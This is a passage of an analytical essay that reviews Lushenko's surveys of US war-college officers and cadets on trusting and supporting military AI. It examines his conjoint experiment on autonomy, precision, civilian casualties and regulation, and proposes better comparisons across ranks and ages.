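Lushenko attributes this support without trust to military culture. He suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare they would not prefer, above all minotaur warfare, which he considers the basis of new Army and Navy warfighting concepts. In the podcast with his colleagues, he said that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because military leaders describe AI as a game changer that the US must use to keep its lead over an adversary. He later added that officers may have no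 choice about adopting AI if policymakers and their superiors order it, although seniority gives them some latitude over how they do so.

An officer who has heard this message for years might rate support 4 and trust 2. But Lushenko describes no question about obligation in the experiment, and no group of officers who read that their leaders had endorsed the system. The same pressure might also inflate reported trust, which would narrow the gap. The public survey also weakens this explanation, because civilians reported more support than trust even though they have no doctrine to endorse and no commanding officer to please. Military culture may widen the gap, but it isn't needed to produce one. A researcher could test its effect by telling half the officers that the Joint Chiefs had approved the system and comparing the gaps.

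Another possibility is that officers expect rivals to adopt AI. Kreps and colleagues called the civilian version of this worry a fear of missing out. An officer might worry that Chinese forces will find and fire on a target in seconds while Americans are still checking the image. Lushenko writes that senior leaders see shortening the "sensor-to-shooter" timeline, the interval between finding a target and attacking it, as the key to defeating a near-peer adversary. This would explain why the gap appeared in a tactical scenario and not in the singleton one, since a delay of a few minutes for human approval matters more in a firefight than in planning a campaign.

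Officers who worried about an AI arms race also tended to trust AI more. If that worry explained the paradox of support without trust, it should have raised their support without raising their trust. It may have raised support more than trust, but Lushenko does not report that comparison. In his separate conjoint experiment, a lack of oversight lowered trust even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting the technology.

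The public survey doesn't settle the matter either. Kreps and colleagues tried to explain their paradox by asking respondents about five beliefs, including fear of missing out, a judgment that benefits outweigh risks, and optimism that safeguards will improve. They then estimated how far each belief accounted for attitudes to AI that replaces human moderators on social media, the application that had lowered support and trust the most. All the beliefs except transparency seemed to matter, and the results for support and trust were nearly identical. A belief that affects both ratings equally can't explain the gap between them, so the analysis helps explain why people disliked automated moderation, but not why they support technologies more than they trust them.

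Approving a system before trusting it can be reasonable, so there may be no paradox to explain. Trust concerns a system's reliability, while support also depends on the alternatives. Suppose gunners defending a base stop 40 of every 100 attacking drones, and a new AI system stops 60. An officer who knows that 40 will still get through has good reason to doubt the system's reliability and equally good reason to want it installed soon. She may also support a weapon so that the Army can test it, because she can't judge whether to trust it while it is only a proposal. Lushenko quotes an analyst on the Joint Staff, a former Air Force colonel, who said it was hard for operators to predict how a system would perform against an adversary who adapts.

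Low trust may also be justified. In the podcast, Henschke distinguished between whether people trust a system and whether it deserves their trust, and he said AI might deserve more or less trust than people give it. If the AI of 2023 was not ready to run a battle, officers who doubted it were right. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that the military should pay less attention to the model's reliability and more to how well people and machines work as a team. On that view, an officer might reasonably support an unreliable program if the people around it could catch its errors in time.

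This last explanation requires the fewest assumptions, and it can apply to civilians as well as officers. It explains the minotaur scenario less well, because people have little chance to catch errors in a system overseen by a machine. It also depends on what officers thought they were supporting, which a single rating of "support" doesn't show. Approving a trial on a test range is prudent even when trust is low, but approving use in combat may be reckless if the system could kill civilians by mistake.

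As an extreme case, Lushenko asks whether officers might support giving a tactical AI system authority over nuclear weapons even if they did not trust it, and he calls this a puzzle that deserves far more testing. His description of the four scenarios does not mention nuclear weapons. Officers who approve of an algorithm that directs a patrol may see no connection between that and a nuclear launch, where one error could be irreversible, so the experiment gives little reason to think they would support giving AI that authority.

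### Moral duty and the fear of an arms race

Lushenko also looked at how officers' other beliefs related to their ratings, after accounting for the scenario each had read. Officers who thought the United States has a moral obligation to use AI-enhanced military technologies abroad trusted and supported them more. He suggests these officers may have had humanitarian assistance and disaster relief in mind. Officers who thought other countries' adoption of AI compels the United States to adopt it too also reported more trust. Those who considered military force necessary to maintain global order were more supportive. More educated officers reported less trust.

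Lushenko says that these beliefs can shape officers' attitudes, but nobody assigned the beliefs at random, so the attitudes could instead shape the beliefs. An officer who already trusts AI to tell a soldier from a farmer may conclude that the United States has a duty to use it, because it would spare civilians. General enthusiasm for technology could also explain all of the answers. The link between moral duty and support is close to a restatement, since a person who thinks the country is obliged to use something will nearly always support its use. The link between moral duty and trust is more informative, because a duty to use AI doesn't imply that it works.

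Lushenko's text doesn't give the size of any of these associations. He hopes that moral beliefs may help officers overcome their distrust. That would have a drawback as well as a benefit, because officers can believe they have a duty to use AI whether or not a particular system can tell a missile launcher from a truck. Lushenko and Sparrow later asked younger respondents about the same four types of warfare in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024).

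## A conjoint experiment at the war colleges: which features raise or lower trust

The four scenarios in Lushenko's first experiment differed only in the level of decision and the type of oversight, so they can't show whether officers care more about human control than about accuracy or civilian deaths. In October 2023 Lushenko also ran a conjoint experiment at the same two colleges, varying nine features of an AI technology at once. He published the full results in January 2026.

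Market researchers often use conjoint experiments. A car maker might ask people to rate imaginary cars whose price, color and fuel economy vary at random, then work out from the ratings how much each feature matters.

### What the officers rated

Each of the nearly 100 officers rated nine imaginary technologies, for a total of more than 800 ratings, according to Lushenko's 2024 article for the Modern War Institute. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55 years old. They all started from the same premise, a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology "against a peer adversary" (an enemy of similar strength). They then read a profile of how the Army used the technology and what resulted.

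| Feature | Levels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air or space | Air |
| Purpose | Strikes, or non-lethal work such as collecting intelligence, relaying communications and protection | Strikes |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | Moderate |
| Autonomy | Manual, mixed-initiative or full | Mixed-initiative |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to, probably, more than 1,000 | 0–2 |
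| Soldiers saved | From 0–2 upward, including 20–22 and 200–220 | 0–2 |
| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium or high | Medium |
| Regulation | None, US or international | None |
| Another country that has adopted it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia |

The top level of civilian casualties is an inference from one officer's comment, which mentions 1,000 to 2,000 of them.

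A computer picked one level of each feature at random, independently of the other eight. Some profiles therefore made little sense, such as a communications relay that caused civilian casualties. Lushenko concedes this but argues that odd combinations resemble the uncertainty of military planning. Planners, though, are usually unsure which of several plausible things will happen. A colonel who reads about a communications relay that killed 200 people may stop taking the exercise seriously.

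To detect careless answers, Lushenko included a question that tested attention and treated one and ten minutes as the time limits for an attentive response. The one-minute limit is lenient, because an officer who finished that quickly had less than seven seconds for each profile. He also had officers rate one profile both before and after the other nine. This check is more reassuring, because their two answers agreed 87% of the time.

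Eight hundred ratings from 100 people are less informative than ratings from 800 people, since an officer who dislikes AI will tend to mark every profile down. Lushenko's margins of error account for this. Repeated ratings have the advantage of letting him compare the same officer's answers to different profiles, but the results still describe about 100 people at two schools.

### Reading the averages and effects

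Officers rated their trust in each technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so the midpoint of 3 becomes .50 and one point on the original scale equals .25.

One of the two statistics he reports is the **marginal mean**, the average rating of all profiles that share one level of one feature, whatever their other features. The marginal mean was .59 for fully autonomous systems (about 3.4 on the original scale) and .68 for mixed-initiative systems (about 3.7).

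An **average marginal component effect** is the change in trust when one feature switches from its baseline to another level, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Because the computer picked each feature independently, this effect is close to the difference between two marginal means. For full autonomy, that difference is .59 − .68 = −.09.

The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, so an effect of −.09 means that average trust fell by about a third of a point (.09 × 4 = .36). This could happen if about a third of the ratings fell by one point and the rest stayed the same. Lushenko describes these effects as changes in the probability that officers trust AI, which would be correct if the officers had answered yes or no. Because they gave ratings, −.09 doesn't mean that 9% fewer officers trusted the system.

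| Change from baseline | Effect (0–1 scale) | Effect (1–5 scale) | Mean trust after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-initiative to full autonomy | −.09 | −0.36 | .59 |
| Moderate to maximum precision | +.11 | +0.44 | .70 |
| Strikes to collecting intelligence | +.07 | +0.28 | .68 |
| Strikes to protection | +.05 | +0.20 | .66 |
| Fewest to most civilian casualties | −.31 | −1.24 | .47 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +.05 | +0.20 | .67 |
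| No regulation to international regulation | +.09 | +0.36 | .67 |
| Change of platform or of other adopter | No clear effect | No clear effect | About .65 |

The effects of autonomy, maximum precision and heavy civilian casualties are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001 for each). The effect of protection is much less certain because it passes only Lushenko's looser threshold (p < .10). He made roughly two dozen comparisons with a baseline, and about two of them would pass that threshold by chance even if no feature had any effect.

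The officers' average rating was around .65, or about 3.6 on the original scale, which is between neutral and trusting, although Lushenko's Modern War Institute article presents them as skeptical of AI. The only average he gives below the midpoint is for systems that caused the most civilian casualties. The overall average would have been lower if more profiles had involved heavy casualties, so the differences between profiles are more informative.

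### How much control officers want

Officers most trusted mixed-initiative systems, in which the machine did some of the work and a person kept some control. They least trusted fully autonomous systems. Trust in manually controlled systems fell in between and differed significantly from both, so trust did not simply rise with the amount of human control.

Their written comments fit this preference. One officer distrusted any autonomous system without human oversight, and another wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." A third said, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI is a big part of the future. Lushenko chose which comments to quote and doesn't report how many officers gave each reason, so the comments illustrate the averages but add little evidence.

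It is less clear why officers trusted manual systems less than mixed ones. They may have thought a person working alone would be too slow or make more mistakes. Or an AI technology with no autonomy may have puzzled them, since it is hard to say what the AI in it does.

What "mixed-initiative" meant to the officers matters a good deal in judging how much control they want. Lushenko writes that he replicated scales of autonomy and precision from studies of public opinion, and he cites two. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied the division of labor between human and machine in three experiments on the American public. The other is the public survey behind the trust paradox, in which Kreps and colleagues described mixed-initiative autonomy as an "on-/off switch between human and machine", full autonomy as having no human in the loop, and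 manual as having no autonomy.

If the officers read similar words, mixed-initiative is closest to a human on the loop, because a person can take over from the machine. The match is loose, because being able to switch control doesn't mean that anyone is watching while the machine has it, or that the machine needs permission to fire. Kreps and colleagues label this level "human-in-the-loop" in their results. In the Modern War Institute article, Lushenko says "not fully autonomous" means that humans supervise the technology's use, which sounds more like on the loop.

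Two officers could both rate the system 4 even if one pictures a drone that fires only after she approves and the other pictures a drone that fires unless he stops it in time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that officers trust a machine more when a person can take control of it, but it doesn't show whether they would insist on approving each strike.

Officers also seem to mind full autonomy more than the public does. In the survey of the public by Kreps and colleagues, trust in fully autonomous systems was about 0.14 points lower than in mixed-initiative ones on the five-point scale, compared with 0.36 points lower among the officers. The public trusted manual and mixed control almost equally. Raising precision from the lowest to the highest level increased trust by similar amounts in both groups, 0.37 points among the public and 0.44 among officers.

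This comparison is rough because the public was mostly rating civilian uses of AI, and people may object less to an autonomous moderator of Facebook posts than to an autonomous weapon. The officers' larger penalty could come from the fact that they were rating weapons rather than from their training. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to show civilians the same profiles the officers rated.

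### Trading supervision for precision

Suppose the Army can buy one of two systems for air strikes. The first has mixed-initiative autonomy and moderate precision, and the second has full autonomy and maximum precision. They are identical in every other way. Both features of the first system are baselines, so its score relative to baseline is zero. The second loses .09 for full autonomy and gains .11 for precision:

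−.09 + .11 = +.02

Based on these figures, officers would trust the autonomous system more by less than a tenth of a point on the original scale, because its better precision would make up for the loss of supervision.

But −.09 is an average over all purposes, and these systems carry out strikes. Lushenko tested whether the penalty for full autonomy depends on the purpose and reports an effect of −.12 for strikes (p < .01). The most natural reading is that −.12 replaces −.09 when the system's job is to strike:

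−.12 + .11 = −.01

Now the supervised system is slightly ahead. Judging from the published margins of error, the sum of two such effects is uncertain by roughly .05 either way, so neither result is distinguishable from a tie.

His wording also allows a second reading, in which −.12 is an extra penalty for strikes on top of the penalty that applies to other purposes. If the profiles used four purposes equally often, an average of −.09 would then require a penalty of −.06 for the other three and −.18 for strikes. In that case the autonomous system comes out clearly behind:

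−.18 + .11 = −.07

The two readings lead to different conclusions about "killer robots". On the first reading, full autonomy lowers trust by .12 in strikes and about .08 elsewhere, a difference of less than a fifth of a point on the original scale. The reported p-value would then show that officers trust autonomous strikes less than supervised ones, but not that they object to autonomy more in strikes than in other work. On the second reading, they object to it about three times as much in strikes as in other work. Lushenko writes in the Modern War Institute article that trust drops sharply when autonomous systems carry out strikes, which fits the second reading better.

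Both calculations assume that precision is worth the same to officers whether or not a person supervises, but one officer's comment suggests otherwise. He wanted precision above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". In the public survey, moderate precision meant that the system was correct 85% of the time, substantial 90% and maximum 99%. If the officers saw the same levels, only the maximum would satisfy him. For an officer like this, an increase from 90% to 99% could determine whether he trusts an autonomous weapon, but it might matter little for a weapon that someone can overrule.

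An average can also hide disagreement. If half the officers cared only about precision and half refused to trust any unsupervised weapon, the two systems could have nearly equal averages. But if a commander bought the autonomous one, half the staff would distrust it.

Trading supervision for precision also has a practical problem. The profiles told officers how precise each system was, and they had no reason to doubt it. In a war, officers would have only results from tests run under conditions that the enemy is trying to change. A supervisor partly guards against the stated precision being wrong, so officers had less need for one in the survey than they would in combat.

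### Civilian casualties, soldiers and the mission

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect. Average trust fell from about .78 at the lowest casualty level to .47 at the highest, or from 4.1 to 2.9 on the original scale. Lushenko writes that officers' trust fell whenever a technology caused more than 20–22 civilian deaths, regardless of how much it contributed to the mission.

The size of an effect depends on how far apart the researcher sets the levels, so a threefold difference in effect doesn't mean that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision. Casualties ran from almost none to probably more than a thousand, while precision may have run only from 85% to 99%. Precision would probably have had a much larger effect if the worst system had been correct half the time, and casualties would have had a smaller one if the highest figure had been 20.

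The casualty effect may also have little to do with AI. Every profile in the experiment included AI, and officers would presumably also give a low rating to a crewed bomber that had killed a thousand civilians. The lower ratings also may not express distrust in Lushenko's sense, a doubt that the system will perform as expected, since a weapon that kills a thousand people every time is reliable. Officers may have used the trust scale to express moral disapproval because they had no other scale for it.

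Officers trusted precise systems more than imprecise ones, even though the two kinds had killed the same number of civilians on average, because the experiment varied precision independently of casualties. The officers may have expected precision to help in later missions, or valued it as a sign of good engineering.

Saving soldiers raised trust, but less clearly. Mean trust was .58 when the technology saved 0–2 soldiers, and the increase from saving 20–22 was too small to distinguish from chance (+.04, p > .10). Trust clearly rose only when the technology saved around 200–220 soldiers, roughly an infantry company. Lushenko infers that officers expect some friendly casualties in a war, at least 20–22 soldiers, or two squads. He uses this inference to argue against scholars who think remote weapons have led to "post-heroic" war, in which soldiers no longer accept risk and moral restraint wears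 away.

The missing effect is weak evidence for that conclusion. With about 100 respondents, a real increase of .04 could fail to reach statistical significance, and .04 is about as large as the effect of a high contribution to the mission, which Lushenko counts as a finding. The evidence on civilians supports his view better. Officers who no longer felt moral constraints would not have rated the deadliest systems so much lower, even when those systems helped to win.

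Some officers weighed civilian casualties against soldiers' lives. One based his trust on the "ratio of civilian casualties to US soldiers saved". He rejected a system that would cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but he would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many Americans. Another officer similarly compared estimated civilian and military deaths.

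An average effect can't represent a rule like that. The first officer would accept a system that causes about 200 civilian casualties if it saved 220 soldiers but reject it if it saved two, so the effect of those casualties on his trust depends on how many soldiers the system saves. The experiment's average falls somewhere between the two reactions and describes neither. To find out how many officers think this way, a researcher would have to analyze civilian casualties and soldiers saved together, or give each officer a series of choices with different ratios of the two.

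### Regulation and other countries

International regulation raised trust by .09 compared with no regulation, the same increase as from full autonomy to mixed-initiative control. The effect was nearly the same (.10) after Lushenko accounted for officers' other beliefs, and it held even for technologies that contributed a lot to the mission. One officer wrote that a lack of oversight had significantly lowered his trust. Another trusted US oversight but thought international oversight was important for ensuring compliance with international law.

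Lushenko stresses that the regulation should be international, but his own figures give little support for that. Mean trust was .67 with international regulation and .66 with US regulation, a difference that could easily be chance. Both were well above the level for no regulation, which works out at about .58, so officers cared more about whether the technology was regulated than about who regulated it. In the public survey, Kreps and colleagues similarly found that trust did not depend on whether government agencies, private industry or users did the regulating, though they had no unregulated condition for comparison.

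Officers also had to imagine what "international regulation" would require, because there was no treaty on autonomous weapons in 2023. Some may have pictured the laws of war, which they already have to follow, while others may have pictured United Nations inspectors.

On average, officers did not trust a technology more if China or Russia had adopted it, although Lushenko had expected them to, out of fear of falling behind. Some felt less confident, and one explained that China "may have adopted counters to it as well", which could compromise the technology. An adversary's adoption might therefore raise some officers' trust and lower others', leaving the average unchanged. The average effect can't distinguish this from officers not caring.

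The platform made no difference either. Lushenko had predicted more trust in ground systems, on the theory that ground combat is more vivid to decision makers than air or space combat. One officer called the domain "unimportant".

Lushenko also found that, apart from the nine features, officers' views of Congress were related to trust. Those who endorsed congressional approval for the military's use of AI trusted the technologies more, by .14, or more than half a point on the original scale. He suggests that approval from politicians may shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. The effect looks large, but the evidence for it is weak (p < .10), and it was the only such pattern among the several beliefs he examined. Officers also stated their views of Congress after rating the profiles, so the ratings could have influenced those views.

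### Battlefield weapons or advice in the war room

The officers read that Army forces were adopting a new technology in a war already under way, and the profiles described platforms, strikes, intelligence collection and soldiers saved. Neither the premise nor the profiles described a program that advises a president or a four-star general on strategy. Lushenko still presents these results as evidence about trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making", which would include advice on whether to escalate a crisis or end a war.

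Lushenko first described the study differently. In the January 2024 Modern War Institute article, the same October 2023 data were about servicemembers' trust in "partnering with AI on the battlefield". By June 2025, when he took the paper to a British conference on international studies, the subject had become strategic decision-making. The journal version then appeared in a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. That same month, the Modern War Institute reprinted the earlier article in *The Autonomy Papers* (2026), so readers could find the results described both ways.

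Lushenko argues that attitudes of trust are "likely scalable" from tactics to campaign planning and strategy. He reasons that war-college officers have to connect these levels, so they may judge AI by the same factors wherever it is used. He adds that ground forces are decisive in a large war, which gives the premise strategic weight. He also cites a study of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues as support, although its title refers to human augmentation, not AI. He writes that scholars who disagree can repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

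The argument is plausible for some features. An officer who wants a person to be able to overrule a drone will probably want the same for a program that drafts war plans. The argument is weaker for precision. If a system marks trucks as launchers, its precision is the share of marked trucks that really are launchers, and the Army can measure that on a test range. If a program recommends a naval blockade, it may be impossible to find out whether it was right, even after the war. Nobody could attribute a definite number of civilian casualties to one piece of strategic advice either, because casualties result from many decisions.

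Lushenko's own research also gives reason to doubt that a survey about AI on the battlefield can simply stand in for one about AI in the war room. He notes in the same article that servicemembers distinguish between the two uses, and in his four-scenario experiment, officers were especially wary of AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. The same features might matter for both uses but with different weights, and only a survey about strategic advice could measure the weights for that use.

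The earlier description fits the evidence better, because the study was about trust in AI that an army uses in a war, and most of it concerned machines on the battlefield. Lushenko also acknowledges that a questionnaire can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of people making decisions in a crisis, a gap that affects both descriptions.

### Do the two war-college studies conflict?

In the conjoint experiment, officers trusted fully autonomous systems least. This seems hard to reconcile with the four-scenario experiment, in which Lushenko found that officers supported tactical AI more under machine oversight (minotaur warfare) than under human oversight.

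The simplest explanation is that one figure measures trust and the other measures support. If so, the penalty of .09 reflects the distrust in the trust paradox, and the two figures do not conflict.

The public survey makes that explanation less convincing. Kreps and colleagues found that full autonomy lowered support by 0.13 points and trust by 0.11. If officers are like the public in this respect, a feature that lowers their trust should lower their support by about as much. The conjoint experiment didn't ask about support, so whether this holds for officers remains open.

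The questions may also have described different things. Some officers may have taken "machine oversight" to mean software that gives soldiers orders, and found that less alarming than a weapon that strikes on its own, because soldiers might refuse an absurd order.

The two experiments also differed in what officers could compare. Each officer in the conjoint experiment read nine profiles in a row, some with a person in control and some without, and the obvious contrast may have encouraged officers to rate full autonomy lower. Officers in the other experiment read one scenario each. Those who read about tactical AI under machine oversight had no human-supervised version to compare it with, and may have thought mainly about its speed.

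Chance could also explain the results. It is a greater concern for the support result, because Lushenko does not give a sample size for it. The penalty for full autonomy comes from a direct comparison with mixed-initiative control, in a sample of known size, with a p-value below .001.

The two studies don't fully agree, but they don't directly contradict each other either. The conjoint experiment is the better evidence on whether officers trust a machine more when a person can step in, and it found that they do. Whether they would still support buying a machine that nobody can stop is a separate question. A researcher could answer it by adding one question to the conjoint survey that asks officers to rate their support for each profile.

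## Cadets and senior officers compared: rank, age and education

The two war-college experiments leave out cadets, who will work with military AI the longest. A cadet who was 20 in 2023 could still be serving in the 2040s, long after most of the colonels in those samples have retired. Researchers often assume that cadets and other junior personnel will trust AI in future wars, according to *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War*, by Lushenko and Sparrow. They usually reason that junior personnel are "digital natives" who grew up with computers and phones, while their seniors are "digital immigrants" who learned to use them as adults.

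Lushenko had relied on this assumption himself in 2023, when he called war-college officers a hard test. In his 2026 article on the conjoint experiment, he gave several reasons to expect distrust from them: they are older, they have decades of service and will have to manage the technology, and military organizations tend to resist inventions that threaten their established missions. Only the first is about age, and a difference between colonels and cadets could come from any of them.

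In the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow warned senior leaders not to assume that younger people will feel and behave as they do, because plans for a new technology may go wrong if its users see it differently. A general who thinks lieutenants trust a targeting program too much might order extra checks on it. If the lieutenants already distrust the program, the checks may only give them another reason not to use it.

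### Lushenko and Sparrow's study of cadets

Lushenko and colleagues discussed the cadet study in their podcast on 28 May 2024, before it appeared online in *Armed Forces & Society* on 18 October. Lushenko said on the podcast that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" (tactical AI under machine oversight) about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions.

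In his 2026 article, Lushenko also cites the cadet study for the claims that servicemembers distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, don't want to hand decisions over to machines entirely, and base their trust partly on whether the AI complies with domestic and international law. War-college officers gave similar answers in the conjoint experiment, where they trusted fully autonomous systems least and regulated systems more than unregulated ones. Cadets and senior officers therefore seem to care about some of the same things. This doesn't show that they trust AI equally, because one group could still rate every system higher than the other does.

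Neither the podcast nor the 2026 article gives the number of cadets, their schools, how and when the researchers recruited them, the wording of the scenarios, or the ratings and test statistics for each type of warfare. Readers should check the journal article for these details before relying on the result. The number of cadets matters most, because showing that two levels of trust are similar takes a larger sample than showing that they are far apart. If 200 cadets had been split evenly among five scenarios, and individual ratings typically differed from the average by about one point, the margin of error on the difference between two scenarios would be about 0.4 points. Two averages could then look the same even if the true gap were a third of a point, which is more than the gap between support and trust in the public survey behind the trust paradox.

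Researchers can compare the cadets' and officers' ratings directly only if both groups read the same scenarios. The conjoint results suggest that even a slight difference in wording, such as mentioning civilian casualties to only one group, could shift trust by more than any plausible effect of age.

### Whether cadets can learn to trust a machine in charge

"Can be trained" is a causal claim, and it is better understood as a prediction. To test it, a researcher would randomly assign some cadets to a course on machine-supervised tactics, then ask all the cadets to rate their trust. Lushenko and colleagues mention no such course, and a scenario experiment changes only what cadets read, not what they have learned.

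The prediction that training would raise cadets' trust in minotaur warfare to the level of their trust in strategic AI suggests that they currently trust minotaur warfare less. War-college officers seem to have had a different concern, since they trusted singleton warfare (strategic AI under machine oversight) least and supported minotaur warfare most.

One possible explanation is that each group is most wary of AI in the job closest to its own. Cadets will lead platoons in a few years, and minotaur warfare would put an algorithm in charge at that level. War-college students are learning to make strategy, which singleton warfare would hand to a machine. This is speculation, and the two results may not conflict. When Lushenko referred to cadets' trust in AI for strategic decisions, he may have meant systems that a human supervises, which the officers also trusted more than singleton warfare.

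Lushenko contrasts cadets, whom he considers trainable, with senior officers, who support AI they distrust. He attributes the officers' support to military culture. But senior officers were once cadets, and they absorbed that culture over two decades of training and service. If the contrast is right, the Army could teach cadets to trust minotaur warfare, and they could still become colonels who support it without trusting it.

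He added that cadets may be digital immigrants as much as natives. That seems right for military AI, because someone who grew up with a phone has years of practice with apps that usually work and do little harm when they fail, but none with software for finding camouflaged missile launchers. The term "digital immigrant" also fits the officers poorly. Most respondents in the conjoint experiment were between 36 and 55 in October 2023, so they were born between about 1968 and 1987, and the youngest were still children when the web reached American homes.

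Some evidence also suggests that young people are wary of AI. Lushenko cites an Ernst & Young report by Merriman (2023) that describes Gen Z, born between 1997 and 2007, as skeptical of it. Almost every cadet in 2024 belonged to that generation. West Point cadets were more worried than the public about dangerous consequences of AI, according to Defense One (2026).

### Rank, education and experience among officers

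Lushenko reports that trust in AI varied across ranks "to a limited degree" in his conjoint experiment with war-college officers, which he takes as a sign that senior officers share a strong professional culture. In the article's main text, he gives no figures for each rank and doesn't say whether colonels trusted AI more or less than majors.

A small difference is weak evidence for a shared culture, because this sample could easily have missed a larger one. Suppose the 100 or so officers were split evenly into a junior and a senior half, and individual officers' average ratings typically varied by .15 on the 0-to-1 scale (an invented figure). The difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about .06 either way, or a quarter of a point on the original scale. A gap that size, two-thirds of the penalty officers gave to full autonomy, could still look like chance. The officers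 were also close in rank, mostly majors to colonels, and had all passed through several of the same promotion boards.

The clearest result about officers' backgrounds is that, in the four-scenario experiment, officers with more education trusted AI less. Lushenko suggests that greater or more specialized knowledge makes officers question what AI can do. But officers need a bachelor's degree to be commissioned, so he was mostly comparing people with one degree to people with two or three, and the additional degrees may have had nothing to do with AI. Education may also be correlated with age or type of job, and skeptical people may be more inclined to stay in school. A researcher could test Lushenko's explanation by asking officers which courses in AI or statistics they had taken.

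The link with education may not be stable either. In the conjoint article, Lushenko reports a pattern in trust for only one of officers' other characteristics and beliefs, their views on congressional approval. He doesn't mention education.

If education lowered trust in AI at every stage of a career, cadets would trust AI more than colonels simply because they had not finished their first degree. That difference would appear to support the digital-native assumption, even though growing up with phones had not caused it.

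Lushenko's articles on the two experiments don't break down results by combat experience, although many officers in the first one had deployed. The closest evidence, from the surveys of controllers and chaplains, is mixed and concerns drones flown by people. Combat experience could plausibly raise an officer's trust in AI, for example after seeing a tired analyst misidentify a truck, or lower it after seeing equipment fail under fire.

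The articles also do not compare the Army with the Navy or one branch with another, though the officers came from both colleges. A gap between the services would not be surprising, because sailors have worked for decades with ship defenses that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves, whereas few soldiers have served beside an autonomous weapon. In the conjoint experiment, the new technology also belonged to the Army, so naval officers were rating another service's equipment. A sample of 100 would include only a handful of officers from each branch, too few to compare artillery officers with logisticians.

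### Why a colonel is not simply an older cadet

If cadets averaged 3.5 and colonels 3.0 on the same question about trust in the same month, age would be only one of several possible causes of the difference.

A single survey can't separate the effects of age and generation, because people of the same age were born at about the same time. If people become more cautious as they get older, the average trust score of today's cadets will fall from 3.5 to about 3.0 by the time they are colonels. If the gap comes from growing up with phones, their average will stay at 3.5, and the Army's colonels in the 2040s will be more trusting than today's.

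Surveying the same cadets again later would help, but it would not settle the question. Suppose the cadets of 2024 are surveyed again in 2049 and their average has fallen to 3.0. The drop could be because they are 25 years older, or because AI has performed worse than they expected. Statisticians call this the age-period-cohort problem. Age is the survey year minus the birth year, so any two of these determine the third, and researchers can separate their effects only by making an assumption about at least one of them.

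Most cadets will leave the military before they could become colonels, and those who stay may differ from those who go. If officers who like new technology leave for better-paid software jobs, colonels will be more skeptical of it than their classmates were, even if nobody has changed their mind. Promotion boards could have a similar effect if they favor cautious officers, or the opposite effect if they favor officers who champion new equipment.

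A colonel may also have approved a strike and had to account for the result, which a cadet has only imagined doing. When the colonel rates an AI system 2 out of 5, she may be thinking about how serious an error would be rather than how often the system makes one. Reading the same sentence, the cadet may also picture a robot with a rifle, while the colonel pictures a program that plans an air campaign.

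Cadets may know more about the technology than senior officers do. West Point cadets study AI, and Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers who tested them, told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now." Differences between these cadets' answers and colonels' could therefore reflect what each group has studied. ROTC cadets might answer differently from both.

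The West Point cadets also took their survey 19 months after the war-college officers took theirs. A lot of AI products and news reached both groups in between, so their answers would not be directly comparable even if the questions had been identical.

### What a better comparison would need

A better study would put the same questions to several ranks in the same month. It should include lieutenants and captains, who rank between the cadets and the mostly senior officers in existing samples and would be among the first to use many of these systems. It could then add comparisons that separate the possible causes.

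| Comparison | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|
| Lieutenants in their thirties who used to be sergeants, and lieutenants in their early twenties | Age or generation from rank |
| Cadets and civilian students of the same age; colonels and civilian managers of the same age | Military life from age and generation |
| Students on the same course, surveyed every few years | Changes over time from differences in rank |
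| The same people as cadets, captains and majors | Changes of mind from who leaves the military |
| Cadets assigned at random to take an AI course or wait a year | The effect of training from everything else |

The comparison in each row has its own limitations. Former sergeants, for instance, are older than young lieutenants but also have years of enlisted experience, so the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to age. Only the comparison in the last row uses random assignment, and only it could directly test whether cadets can be trained to trust minotaur warfare.

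*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys of students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025, partly about whether using AI in military operations is acceptable. Because both groups were at the same career stage, any difference in their answers is unlikely to come from rank, though it could come from other differences between the two classes.

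Bell surveyed US cadets at West Point and in ROTC about when soldiers should accept more danger to protect civilians. The survey shows how to separate the effects of training from those of age, although it was not about AI. Inkstick's *How to Train Your Dragon Part I* reports that the two groups held fairly similar views as freshmen. If West Point and ROTC seniors then disagree, their ages can't explain it, and their similar starting views make it less likely that the two programs simply attracted different people. A survey on AI could likewise start with freshmen who have not yet taken any military courses on the subject.

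Comparing cadets with senior officers reliably would require larger samples than most surveys have used so far. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point, a study needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap between cadets and colonels. For a gap of 0.2 points, it needs about 400 per group.

It is harder still to test whether human oversight raises trust more among colonels than among cadets. Such a study needs four groups, because half the cadets and half the colonels would read about a supervised system and the rest about an unsupervised one. To detect a half-point difference between the two effects, each group needs about 125 people, which means 250 colonels. One war college might not supply that many volunteers, so several might have to cooperate.

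### Whether familiarity makes people wiser

Even a perfect comparison of cadets and senior officers would show only which group trusts AI more, not which group is right. In the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Sparrow objected to the common inference that because young people have grown up with digital technology, everyone else should defer to them. He said there are two possible explanations for why a generation stops worrying about a technology.

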